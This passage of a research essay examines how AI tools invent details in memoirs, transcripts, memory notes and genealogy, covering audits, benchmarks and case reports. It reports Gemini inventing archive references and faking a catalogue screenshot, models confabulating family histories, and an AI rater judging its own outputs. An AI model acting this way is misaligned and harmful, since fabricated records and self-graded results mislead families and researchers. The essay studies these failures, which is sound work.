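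Most of rater B's disagreements with the original audit were over whether an entry was weak or unverified. In the entry for 22 January, Renze is working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The original auditors called it unverified because no record supports the figure, while both new raters called it weak because the job was real. The rubric permits either verdict because it doesn't define what counts as a setting. Renze now proposes reserving "weak" for scenes that contain a specific, named and datable item from the record, but she has not applied that rule to the published verdicts.

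This matters for Renze's explanation of the failures, "grounded drift", in which the models placed real people, employers and places in invented scenes. She writes that the weak class was the largest in all three ratings (the original audit and those of raters B and C), but in rater B's table it ties for largest with the unverified class, at 26 entries each. Her comparison doesn't include a later rating, in which another AI rater, rater E, called 43 of 60 original entries unverified and 16 weak. Renze had said her account would fail if unverified entries dominated, and by rater E's verdicts they do.

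Rater E saw only short excerpts from the archive, however, and may have missed evidence that a person or employer was real. The book certainly contains unsupported scenes in real settings, but it is unclear how common they are.

Ratings for the contradicted class also varied. Rater B put six of 60 entries in it, rater C put one and rater E put none. The invented children are a clear error, but the 5.2% figure depends on who rated the entries and how much of the archive they could see.

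Using several AI raters helps less than it might seem, because they can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on choosing the better of two replies. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. These numbers may not apply to rating memoir scenes, which is a different task, but the concern about shared mistakes still does.

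An AI model also drafted the paper, and an earlier version of the paper's disclosure statement wrongly described the verdicts as entirely human work. External review caught the error, and Renze discloses it.

Even so, the main result could hold despite many rating errors. If the original auditors had missed three genuine, documented scenes for every one they found, there would be 48 verified entries, and 86.9% of the entries would still fail.

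### Newer models, with and without her records

Models from 2025 generated the book, so Renze repeated the exercise in August 2026 for 60 of the days. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each received the archived prompt and the day's quotation. In another condition, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records (a form of *grounding*) and instructions to use only corroborated material, indicate when it lacked information, and not invent employers, events, people or dates.

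| Version of the 60 entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals, as rated by rater E | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without records | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without records | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts and instruction | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

Renze discarded a first round of ratings because the agent that rated the entries had also generated them and knew which condition each came from. The new raters, who did not know the conditions, saw only excerpts from her archive, which may be why they marked nothing as contradicted.

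The improvement from 0 to 10 verified scenes is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013). The remaining 83.3% is harder to interpret, because on many days the model may have had no usable excerpts. To find excerpts, a program took up to six words from the day's quotation and searched the archive for lines that contained them. A quotation about patience would bring up lines containing the word "patience", whether or not they told a story.

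On such a day, the model should have said that it had no suitable memory. But raters had instructions to mark any entry with nothing checkable as unverified, so an honest admission counted as a failure. Some of the 24 unverified entries may be such admissions, though Renze doesn't report how many.

The 26 weak entries are more worrying because the rater found unsupported details added to real settings, even though the model had clear instructions not to invent events. The rater may have missed support elsewhere in the archive for some of these entries, but probably not for all 26.

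Renze also introduced the excerpts and the instruction together, without testing a model that had permission to say "I don't know" but no excerpts. That test would have shown whether GPT-5.4 fills the gap only because the template demands it. In the 50-question test described earlier, GPT-4o stopped hallucinating when told to abstain, which suggests that permission alone might have greatly reduced the invention.

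Neither model was its maker's best at the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*) and had a more powerful class of models, GPT-5.6, by the end of June. *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (Axios, 2026) described Sonnet 5 as a lower-priced model that approached the performance of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Stronger models might follow the grounding instruction better, but they would have no more information about Renze's undocumented evenings.

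### How much of the failure the prompt explains

The template required an anecdote for every day but supplied none. A model that followed it had to reuse a fact from the sample days, recall something published about Renze, or make something up, and 366 entries would soon use up the true material. The 96.7% therefore mostly measures what happens when someone asks for memories without providing them, not how often AI invents scenes in memoirs generally. But people do make such requests, as Renze did for a gift book, and neither of the newer models gave her a single verified scene.

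Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, provide better evidence that the task affects how much models invent. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 constructed people and set six writing tasks. An AI judge then sorted 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them, allowing one step of common-sense inference. About 27% of claims went beyond the evidence when the model had to choose a birthday gift, compared with 59% when it had to describe the person's apartment, which is closer to writing a memoir scene. Models differed much less, from 35% for the best to 49% for the worst.

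Models can do far better when the request is open and the person has a public career. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Monperrus asked models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. GPT-4o, which Renze also used to help write her book, made two. His count should be compared with Renze's 5.2%, not her 96.7%, because he counted only statements he knew to be wrong. The models could also keep to his published career, whereas Renze's template required details beyond hers.

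### What a better study would need

A better study would include several people, some with no public career, and would compare their judgments with diaries written at the time. The subjects' judgments are valuable but not sufficient, because someone might reject a true scene they had forgotten. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024), a cognitive psychologist, tested himself on 24 years of diary entries he had never reread. He remembered 63.9% of 2,542 recorded events, and his guesses at their dates were wrong by about a year and a half on average. His study also shows that research on one person can be worthwhile, provided nobody treats its percentages as rates for everyone.

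The prompts should vary one thing at a time. For the same gap, researchers could demand a vivid anecdote, make a neutral request, or allow the model to leave the gap open, each with and without relevant records. They should count admissions of ignorance separately, so that a model isn't scored the same for declining to invent a scene as for inventing one.

The raters also need to be tested. Researchers could take real but unpublished episodes from the diaries, have a model rewrite them in the style of the other entries, and mix them in. The share that raters verified would show how often they recognise a true scene when the evidence is available, which Renze's samples could not show. Sun and colleagues ran a partly similar check. A person who could not see the AI judge's labels classified 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's four classes, and agreement (kappa) was 0.863. Sampling each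 class equally avoids the problem that makes Renze's simpler comparison so hard to interpret, although a second human rater would have strengthened the check.

Auditors should also judge individual details. Renze's auditors gave each central scene one label, so a page with one invented gesture and a page with an invented car crash could both be labeled weak. Rosa's granddaughter would find a list more useful if it confirmed the shoes and the orange and flagged the peel in the coat pocket.

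## Tests of tools that work from a person's own words

Unlike Renze's template, which asked for memories without supplying any, many memoir tools start with a person talking. Suppose Rosa's granddaughter finds a cassette on which Rosa, in old age, tells the story of the shoes and the orange. One program transcribes the tape, another condenses the transcript into notes, and a language model writes a chapter from the notes. Any of these stages could add a detail that Rosa never mentioned, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

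### Words that nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings through it for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings, which averaged ten seconds, came from interviews in which 437 people talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

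To find invented passages, the researchers transcribed every recording twice with Whisper, once in April and once in early May. They picked out recordings where the two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the real speech, then checked them by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were the same in both transcripts. At a rate of 1.4%, an hour of talk split into 360 ten-second pieces would contain about five invented passages.

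Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented transcripts harmful, mostly because they added violence, false associations or phrases typical of online video presenters. The false associations (13%) matter most for family history because they include made-up names, relationships and illnesses. One speaker described a girl who called her dad to rescue a cat from a tree, and Whisper added "That's my daughter." Another mentioned three men who provided care, and Whisper added the names Mike and Coleman and a reference to an uncle. A genealogist who found either addition in the transcript of a grandmother's tape would reasonably treat it as evidence of a relative.

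Pauses matter because these recognisers write text by prediction. One part encodes the sound, and another, the *decoder*, predicts each word from the sound and the words already written. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) explains that when researchers mask the audio or insert silence, the decoder has to rely on the language patterns it has learned. During a long pause, Whisper is therefore in much the same position as the base model that had to name Michael Batkin's sport. It added "Thank you for watching!" after one speaker broke off in the middle of a sentence about Cinderella and the prince.

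In Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, stretches without speech made up 41% of the time for people with aphasia and 15% for the control group. Whisper invented passages in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Pauses alone seem to have a modest effect. In the study's regression, which holds aphasia and other factors constant, raising the share of time without speech from 15% to 41% increases the odds of an invention by about 28%.

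Much of the same team studied the question again, using longer recordings from the same archive, in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Their regression implies a larger increase, about 74%, for the same change in silence. They confirmed 56 inventions by Whisper, 53 of them in the speech of people with aphasia.

Neither study found a clear effect of age itself. But *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists frequent pauses among the features of speech in old people with failing memories, and reports that Whisper transcribes older adults with dementia less accurately. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), which tested recognisers on older Dutch speakers, gives ten examples from the 50 worst transcripts. Five of the ten examples had no connection in sound or meaning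 with what the person had said.

### Whether newer recognisers have fixed this

Whisper improved quickly. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had produced inventions, and only 12 still did. They also ran the 187 through five rival companies' services, found no inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That test was weak because they had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures, and a rival might fail on different ones. Mei and colleagues ran a fairer test with a broader sample and also found no inventions in the rivals' transcripts, but those transcripts date from October 2023.

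The conclusion no longer holds for current systems. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of clips in which people marked the text that speech recognisers had invented, reports that every system tested invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. A family should expect far lower rates from an ordinary interview. On standard recordings of English speech, most of the recognisers in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) had a rate of 0.014%, or about one recording in 7,000. The rates were higher, up to 1.78%, for speech that switches between languages, such as an interview with a grandmother who speaks both English and Italian in it.

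The results are much worse when there is no speech at all. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), two recent systems, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 86.88% of clips without speech, and they reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. Results for the same model vary a lot with the clips. An earlier test by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3%.

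So a clear recording of continuous speech is now fairly safe to transcribe, but the silent stretches of an old cassette probably aren't. Whisper is also still in use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the recogniser that people actually run, and notes that developers train other recognisers on its transcripts.

The newer systems' errors may also be harder to spot. With 30% of the audio masked, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* counted 51,797 insertions from a small version of Whisper, of which 86% were loops that repeated the same phrase. Qwen3-1.7B made 1,353 insertions, and 3% were loops. Nearly all the rest completed a sentence or substituted different content. A reader would notice a phrase repeated many times but could easily miss a neat ending added to a sentence that Rosa left unfinished.

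### Notes about the speaker

Tools that interview someone over many months need a way to recall earlier conversations. Many use a *memory system*, a program that extracts short notes about the user, updates them when something changes, and retrieves them when they seem relevant. If a finished memoir chapter gives a friend the wrong name, the cause could be an incorrect note, a missed correction, or a writing model that failed to use a correct note. Testing only the final answers doesn't reveal which of these caused the error.

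In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested extraction, updating and answering separately. They invented 20 users, each with a personality, a career and changing tastes, and generated 30,073 rounds of conversation between these users and an assistant. Scripting the lives gave them an answer key of 14,948 facts. Human annotators checked a little over half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

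The part of the design most useful for memoirs is a set of 2,648 false details that the assistant mentions and the user neither confirms nor corrects. A good system should leave these out of its notes. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system still saves the detail about Mark.

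The table gives results for the shorter of two versions of the test. Chen and colleagues couldn't score Zep's extraction, because its software doesn't let outsiders list the notes from a session.

| System | True facts noted | False details ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered with wrong or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
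| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

MemOS recorded the most true facts, but it also saved more than half of the false details. Memobase left out four in five of the false details, but this seems to be mainly because it recorded so little overall. In the longer version of the test, which pads each history with unrelated chat, MemOS left out only 28.9% of the false details.

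This is a serious problem for an interviewing tool. The tool might say "your mother must have been so proud", and an old woman who is tired or polite might let it pass. The tool could then save the mother's pride as something the woman had said, and nothing in the notes passed to the writing model would distinguish it from details she did give, such as the orange.

The systems rarely invented details when updating facts (about 1% or less for every system), but most of them missed more than half of the changes, so they had few chances to make a wrong update. They often missed a change because they had never noted the original fact.

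The rankings call for caution because several of HaluMem's authors also worked on MemOS, the top-ranked system, and because GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers. Neither problem accounts for the low absolute scores, since even MemOS answered a third of the questions wrongly or not at all.

### Questions about things the user never said

HaluMem also includes 828 questions, nearly a quarter of the total, about details that never came up in the conversations. These are like asking what Rosa's mother was called. The memory systems did better on them than on questions that required combining several facts or tracking changes.

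That is encouraging, but none of HaluMem's six question types involves writing a scene, where a missing detail is less obvious. If the granddaughter asks for the mother's name, a model can check its notes and find none, but if she asks for a page about the departure, nothing in the request draws attention to the missing name, and the model may invent one.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 concern a related problem, in which something the user said is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 400 such cases, including one where a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. A third of the test questions assume the old fact still holds, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The best model got 55.2% right overall, and models often accepted the outdated premise. This suggests that models could also accept a confident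 false assumption in a family member's question ("describe how Grandma felt when she left Naples with her mother"), although *STALE* didn't test assumptions with no basis at all.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, likewise found that models and memory systems frequently reused outdated facts. Their scoring deducts points for this, which makes sense for an assistant that books restaurants. But a memoir needs the old facts too. If Rosa moves away from Italy, it is still true that she once lived there. A memoir tool should keep outdated facts and date them, and a high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that it would.

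To build their test, Uddin and colleagues had language models write conversations from a complete, detailed script. The models sometimes added plausible personal details that weren't in it. To keep these out, the researchers had three models check each conversation, sent it back for rewriting unless all three approved, and had people inspect a 5% sample. A company that sells memoirs could use the same checking procedure, with the customer's own words as the script.

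### From interview to chapter

StorySage, the autobiography system whose users sometimes found their emotions overstated, both conducts the interviews and drafts the text. Talaei and colleagues divided the work among several language-model agents. An Interviewer asks questions and can look up earlier answers. In the background, a Session Scribe splits each answer into separate memories, labels them with dates, places and people, and proposes follow-up questions. After the conversation, a Planner groups the new memories and decides where they belong, and a Section Writer turns them into prose. Another agent then searches the stored memories for gaps and prepares questions for the next session.

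That last step is probably the best idea in the system, because it lets StorySage ask about a gap instead of inventing something to fill it. If Rosa were alive, StorySage could ask her who came to see her off.

The system also has some direct safeguards. The Section Writer receives the user's original words along with the notes, and has instructions to link its sentences to particular memories and not to add stories beyond them. Users can edit the draft after every session. The Planner checks for memories the plan has left out, but not for sentences that no memory supports. Talaei and colleagues suspect that this check made some drafts repetitive.

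The researchers first tested StorySage on simulated users. GPT-4o mini played four public figures, including the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Esther Duflo, using their Wikipedia biographies. Each simulated user completed ten sessions of 20 questions. The researchers compared StorySage with a simpler system that had a fixed list of opening questions and one writing agent. An AI judge then counted how many claims in each autobiography were supported by the user's answers.

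| Underlying model | Claims supported, StorySage | Claims supported, simpler system | Memories included, StorySage | Memories included, simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.8% | 96.4% | 99.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.6% | 96.2% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 77.2% |

The extra agents clearly helped the system include more of what the user said, but they made little difference to the number of invented details, which was low in both systems. Talaei and colleagues attribute both systems' accuracy to the fact that each writer sees the user's own words.

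These scores can't be fairly compared with those of GPT-5.4, whose entries failed verification 83.3% of the time even with excerpts from Renze's archive. Talaei and colleagues checked single claims against a conversation, while Renze checked whole scenes against an archive. Some of StorySage's large advantage is probably real, because its writer had fresh answers about the events it was describing, while Renze's program found its excerpts by matching words from a quotation.

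The score measures only whether the autobiography matches the simulated interview, even if the interview contains invented details. If GPT-4o mini, playing Doudna, made up a childhood anecdote and the autobiography repeated it, the judge would count the claim as supported.

### What 28 users thought

Talaei and colleagues then recruited 28 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Half used StorySage and half began with the simpler system. Everyone had two 15-minute interviews and read the resulting drafts. StorySage's autobiographies averaged 1,064 words and 33 memories, compared with 557 words and 14 memories for the simpler system. Users rated StorySage's autobiographies as more complete (a median difference of one point on a seven-point scale, p = 0.003). Accuracy ratings were high for both systems and didn't differ significantly (p = 0.327).

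Thirteen people who had started with the simpler system later rated StorySage too. Eight preferred StorySage, three preferred the simpler system and two had no preference. One of the three said StorySage presented information less accurately.

Talaei and colleagues report that neither system introduced inaccurate memories. They attribute the overstated emotions, and some adjectives users never used, to GPT-4o's post-training, which they believe encourages a positive tone. They concede that letting users edit the text doesn't solve the underlying problem.

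An added emotion can distort a story even when its other details are accurate. Suppose Rosa told the story of the shoes as a grievance, because someone had cheated a hungry young woman, and the chapter has her smiling over the orange. The shoes, the orange and the ship would all match her words, yet her descendants would misunderstand how she felt. A living user can object to the smile, but a granddaughter working from notes would have no way to know it was wrong, and even the transcript would not preserve Rosa's tone of voice.

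The study was also short, and its participants were probably unlike the people whose memoirs families most urgently want to record. Upwork's users tend to be fairly young, and most participants used AI tools often. The study did not test how well someone aged 88 can judge whether a sentence on the screen is something they remember.

### Private lives and public ones

A family would want to know whether the finished page contains anything their relative didn't say, and whether any such additions matter. Each test covers part of that question, and the tests involve different kinds of lives.

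| Test | Whose facts | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Real people's, mixed with fairy tales and picture descriptions | Added passages absent from the recording |
| Chen and colleagues | Fictional people's | A note or answer that departs from the conversation |
| Talaei and colleagues, simulation | Public figures' | A claim absent from the simulated answers |
| Talaei and colleagues, user study | Real people's private memories | Whatever the users noticed and minded |

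Fictional people are a better stand-in for Rosa than famous ones because no model can have read about them in training, so anything a model adds about them is a guess. With a public figure, a model that goes beyond the interview may happen to add something true. Only the user study had people judge text based on their own private memories, and it asked for an overall rating, not a list of wrong sentences.

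The usual scores also take little account of how much an error matters. Mei and colleagues criticise the *word error rate* for this. It is the standard measure for speech recognisers, and counts the words a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out. Transcribing a stutter in full can add as many words as inventing a relative, and so raise the error rate just as much. Chen and colleagues weight facts by importance in one of their measures of what a system remembers, but not in their measure of the false details it saves.

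A more basic problem is that each test treats the output of the previous stage as correct. Koenecke and colleagues compared transcripts with what people said, but a memory system starts from the transcript, and a writing model starts from the notes. If a speech recogniser inserts an uncle into the transcript during one of Rosa's pauses, a memory system that records the transcript accurately will save him, and a writing model that follows its notes will include him in the chapter with a link to that memory. An automatic check of the chapter against the transcript would then mark him as supported. Someone would have to listen to that part of the tape to find out that Rosa had said nothing.

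## Reported cases in family history research

Genealogists mostly want facts, such as the date Rosa sailed, each with a reference to the record that supports it. Anyone with access to the catalogue can check such a reference, so family history has produced some of the clearest documented cases of AI inventing details.

### The will of Francis Beaton

The fullest account is *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine. Lyn James, a family historian who uses free AI tools on most of her research days, asked Google's Gemini to help her trace Richard Beaton. The Prerogative Court of Canterbury had accepted Beaton's will as valid in 1590. This church court handled the wills of wealthy people and people with property in more than one diocese.

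According to Gemini's reply, the court's indexes also listed wills for Thomas Beaton, from 1639, and Francis Beaton, from 1652. James found Richard's and Thomas's wills in Discovery, the UK National Archives' online catalogue, but couldn't find one for Francis. Thomas's will was real, which probably made the claim about Francis's easier to believe.

When she asked for help finding it, Gemini gave her four references in the series PROB 11/221, all of which belonged to other men. PROB 11/221/421, for example, is the will of Lazarus Swett.

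James then asked Gemini to explain its method and to create a JPEG of its search result. It sent her an image that resembled a page of The National Archives' website, with another incorrect reference. The image lacked the correct logo and misspelled "Archives" as "Arrchives".

When James asked where the image had come from, Gemini replied that an AI tool had generated it and that it had no live connection to the archive's database. She also asked how it had found the record, and it answered that it had guessed plausible numbers for the series, made up details about "quires" (gatherings of pages) to sound more authoritative, and faked the search result to support the rest.

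This apparent confession is more generated text, and a chatbot facing an accusation is likely to produce an admission that fits it. James could check parts of the admission, since the references were wrong and the image was plainly fake. But nothing in the conversation shows how the model arrived at its numbers, or that it was trying to sound authoritative. Models can misdescribe their own workings even without being accused. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, although its internal features had done the sum differently.

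The admission also repeats the original fault, because it includes an unqualified statement that the series contains no will for a Francis Beaton of Mudford. If Gemini had no access to the catalogue, it had no basis for that statement either. James's own unsuccessful search is much better evidence that the will isn't there.

The magazine then ran its own test, asking Gemini for all the court's records for men called Beaton in seventeenth-century Dorset. Gemini listed five, none of them for Francis. The references were again wrong, and the first led to the will of Thomas Crouche. The list also left out the genuine will from 1639, which the article attributes to Thomas Beaton in one place and Richard in another. The magazine tried only once and asked a different question, but the result suggests that the false references didn't depend on James's long conversation or her repeated requests for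 the same will.

### A marriage in Boston and a father in Berlin

In summer 2025, someone asked ChatGPT for the marriage record of two people in Boston in the late 1700s. According to *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research*, by the US genealogical organisation American Ancestors, ChatGPT supplied a date and three plausible sources: the website FamilySearch, American Ancestors' own website and the Massachusetts State Archives. The person then asked American Ancestors to find the record. Its staff searched the databases and checked the exact pages ChatGPT had cited in the city's record books, but found nothing.

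The books show that ChatGPT's page references are wrong, but the couple may still have married in Boston, on another date or even that one, with no surviving record. ChatGPT went beyond the evidence when it supplied a date, and a family that rejected the marriage altogether would do the same.

Andrew Jakubowicz, an Australian sociologist, was researching refugees from wartime Europe when he asked Gemini about Peter Muszkat, a Sydney sports journalist. He asked who Muszkat's father was and what had happened to him. *The Dangers of AI in Humanities and Social Science Research* reproduces the answers, which Jakubowicz first published in August 2026.

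Gemini first identified Peter's father as Kurt Muszkat, a Jewish resident of Berlin whom the Nazis arrested soon after Peter's birth in 1938 and later murdered. In this account, Peter's mother, Ilse, escaped with the baby and eventually reached Sydney. Jakubowicz asked where this information came from and mentioned the name Leopold Muszkat. Gemini then changed the father to Leopold, a Polish Jew who had died in the Holocaust. It attributed the story to Holocaust archives such as Yad Vashem and the Arolsen Archives, Australian newspapers and the National Library of Australia.

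When Jakubowicz objected that this was untrue, Gemini withdrew both stories and reasonably replied that public records contained no verified information about Peter's father. Jakubowicz then mentioned that Leopold had been part owner of the Coq d'Or restaurant in Sydney and asked when he had died. Despite its earlier reply, Gemini answered that Leopold had died in October 1967, aged 52, after surviving the Holocaust and becoming a prominent restaurateur.

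Leopold can't have died both in the Holocaust and in 1967, so at least one of the answers was false. The transcript is better evidence than the AI-written summary Jakubowicz published with it, because the summary says Gemini "did not retract" when challenged and omits the first withdrawal, arguably the most interesting part of the exchange.

People have reported this kind of invention since chatbots became popular. In June 2023, Seaver tested Google Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, by asking it about Gustaf Sporowski, the great-grandfather of another genealogist, Lisa Louise Cooke (*Beware of the A.I. Chatbots for Genealogy*, 2023). Bard's answer falsely described Sporowski as a mayor of San Diego. Cooke had asked a chatbot the same question and received a different answer, and neither answer matched her research.

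Seaver then asked about his own ancestor Devier James Lamphier, born in Lorraine, New York, in 1839, whose father he had spent years trying to identify. Bard supplied a father, but Seaver searched the 1850 census and found no such family. When he asked whether Bard had made up the answer, it gave a stock reply that its knowledge of this person was limited, and it repeated that reply when he next asked a similar question.

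### What the cases have in common

| Case | Real, or supplied by the user | Invented | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaton | A surname, a court and a record series | References and a search result | A catalogue search |
| Boston | A couple's names and three suitable sources | A record on particular pages | Staff turned to the pages |
| Muszkat | Names, a restaurant and well-known archives | Incompatible life stories with archival backing | The user's knowledge, and the contradictions |
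| Lamphier | A name, a birthplace and a birth year | A father | A census search |

In each case the model invented a link between something real and something plausible, as the theory of arbitrary facts would predict. A model can easily learn that a will from this court has a reference number beginning with PROB 11, but only the catalogue links the last digits to a particular man.

Naming real archives makes the invention more persuasive, because a person who reads "Yad Vashem" may assume that somebody has already checked it. It also wastes other people's time. American Ancestors' staff had to search for a record when their only reason to think it existed was that ChatGPT had described it.

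The Muszkat conversation also fits the hypothesis that true details about an unknown person weaken a model's default "I don't know". Gemini had just responded that it had no information about the father. After Jakubowicz mentioned a restaurant, it produced a new life story. But he also asked a more specific question, so the restaurant may not have caused the change.

Case reports establish that models invent family history, and they show in detail how this happens, but they can't show how often. Researchers have no reason to tell a magazine about a correct reference, which makes invention look more common than it is. But those who copy a false reference without checking never find out, which makes invention look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

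Hallucination rates measured on other subjects don't establish how often models invent details in family history. American Ancestors quotes rates of 33% and 48% for two advanced OpenAI models and concludes that users were getting wrong information more than a quarter of the time. Those figures come from OpenAI's PersonQA test, which asks questions about public figures. The rate for questions about an eighteenth-century couple in Boston could be much higher, because so little about them is public, or much lower if the model can search the right database.

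### Names read into faded records

James had some reason to believe Francis Beaton existed, because a transcription of Richard's will mentioned a son of that name. But she had used Gemini to transcribe the will, so even the son's existence needs to be checked against the original handwriting.

Models that read images also write by prediction, so when the marks on a page are too faint to read, they write likely words instead, much as Whisper does during a pause. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recognised an eighteenth-century Dutch document as a letter but couldn't read it, and wrote the Dutch for "This is a letter" in place of the contents.

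That mistake is harmless because nobody would believe it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports more dangerous ones. The researchers tested older text-recognition programs and newer vision-language models on 175 pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, mostly typewritten and badly degraded on microfilm. Where the software allowed it, they instructed the model not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable.

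The newer models were generally more accurate. The best, Qwen 3.6, got 1.72% of characters wrong on a typical page, compared with 5.74% for the best older program. But where a patch had no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models the researchers compared wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable. Different models wrote different words, which strongly suggests that the words didn't come from the page.

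The models also added people to lists of names, even where the typing was clear, and replaced one person's name with another's, usually in legible text. These replacements have little effect on the standard score. Replacing a seven-letter surname on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the error rate, about the same as seven misread letters scattered across the page, but it makes the record appear to be about somebody else. Gardella and colleagues don't report how often the models invented names, and they tested only models they could run on their own computers.

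Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, show that correcting a transcript can make it both more accurate and more misleading. They trained a program to read heavily abbreviated Latin court rolls, then had Gemini 3 Pro correct the program's output without seeing the manuscript. Across 20 test cases, this cut the share of wrong words from 17.8% to 11.9%.

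They then looked closely at four lines from an unfamiliar roll and sorted the errors by how easily a reader would notice them.

| | Program alone | After Gemini's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong or missing words that a reader might not notice | 1 | 3 |

Gemini fixed most of the obvious nonsense. It also dropped one word and changed a short word that the transcription program had read correctly from a clear part of the manuscript. Four lines are far too few to give a reliable error rate, but the pattern worried the researchers enough that they recommended against using the corrected version without the original transcription beside it.

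Zhang and colleagues also asked Gemini to read the 20 cases directly from the images. In nine of them (45%), it produced text that appeared nowhere in the manuscript. That rate is a poor guide to what a careful family historian would see, because the prompt told Gemini to take its best guess and not to mark anything as uncertain. The researchers also expected rapid improvement, since the previous version of Gemini couldn't read the rolls at all.

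*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures on how often models fill in missing details. It tested nine models on 49 handwritten maternity records from South Africa. Many boxes on the records were blank, and the models should have left them blank. GPT-5.4 filled in 6% of the blank boxes, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, filled in 23%.

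Some of those entries may be real words in the wrong box, because busy staff often wrote outside the lines. But Pather and colleagues also report that when models couldn't interpret a box, they left it blank, chose the closest plausible value or made something up, without flagging the problem. Models may be similarly prone to invent a father's name when that column is empty in a parish register.

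Models are especially prone to inventing parts of names because the surrounding words give few clues to them. In an experiment on Uruguayan birth certificates, models that learned to transcribe and standardise names in one step sometimes gave middle names to people who had none (Bottaioli, Tarride and colleagues, 2025, *Normalized vs Diplomatic Annotation*, cited in Clérice, Bawden and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*).

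Clérice and colleagues sensibly propose expanding an initial only when the context makes the name clear. In a medical text, "G. dixit" ("G. said") can safely become "Galenus dixit", because readers would expect the physician Galen. In a charter, "S. Parisiensis" might be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else from Paris, so the transcriber should leave the "S." alone. Genealogists constantly face ambiguous initials like this, and a model that expands them to the most common name will often produce a plausible ancestor who never existed.

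AI models have also become better at reading old handwriting. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* puts the character error rate of Transkribus, long the best-known specialist system, at 8%, and argues that a general-purpose model has now overtaken such systems. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports that Gemini 3 reads historical handwriting about as well as people do, though it still makes four or five errors a page, not counting capitals and punctuation. Whether that is good enough depends on where the errors fall, because one wrong heir in a will might send a researcher to the wrong family, while a few misspelled adjectives would do no harm.

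Errors made by older software tend to be easy to spot. American Ancestors shows a record in which text recognition misread "Harvard College" as "Harman Collens", a name odd enough that most readers would check the original. A fluent AI model might well have written "Henry Collins", which few people would have checked.

### Altered portraits

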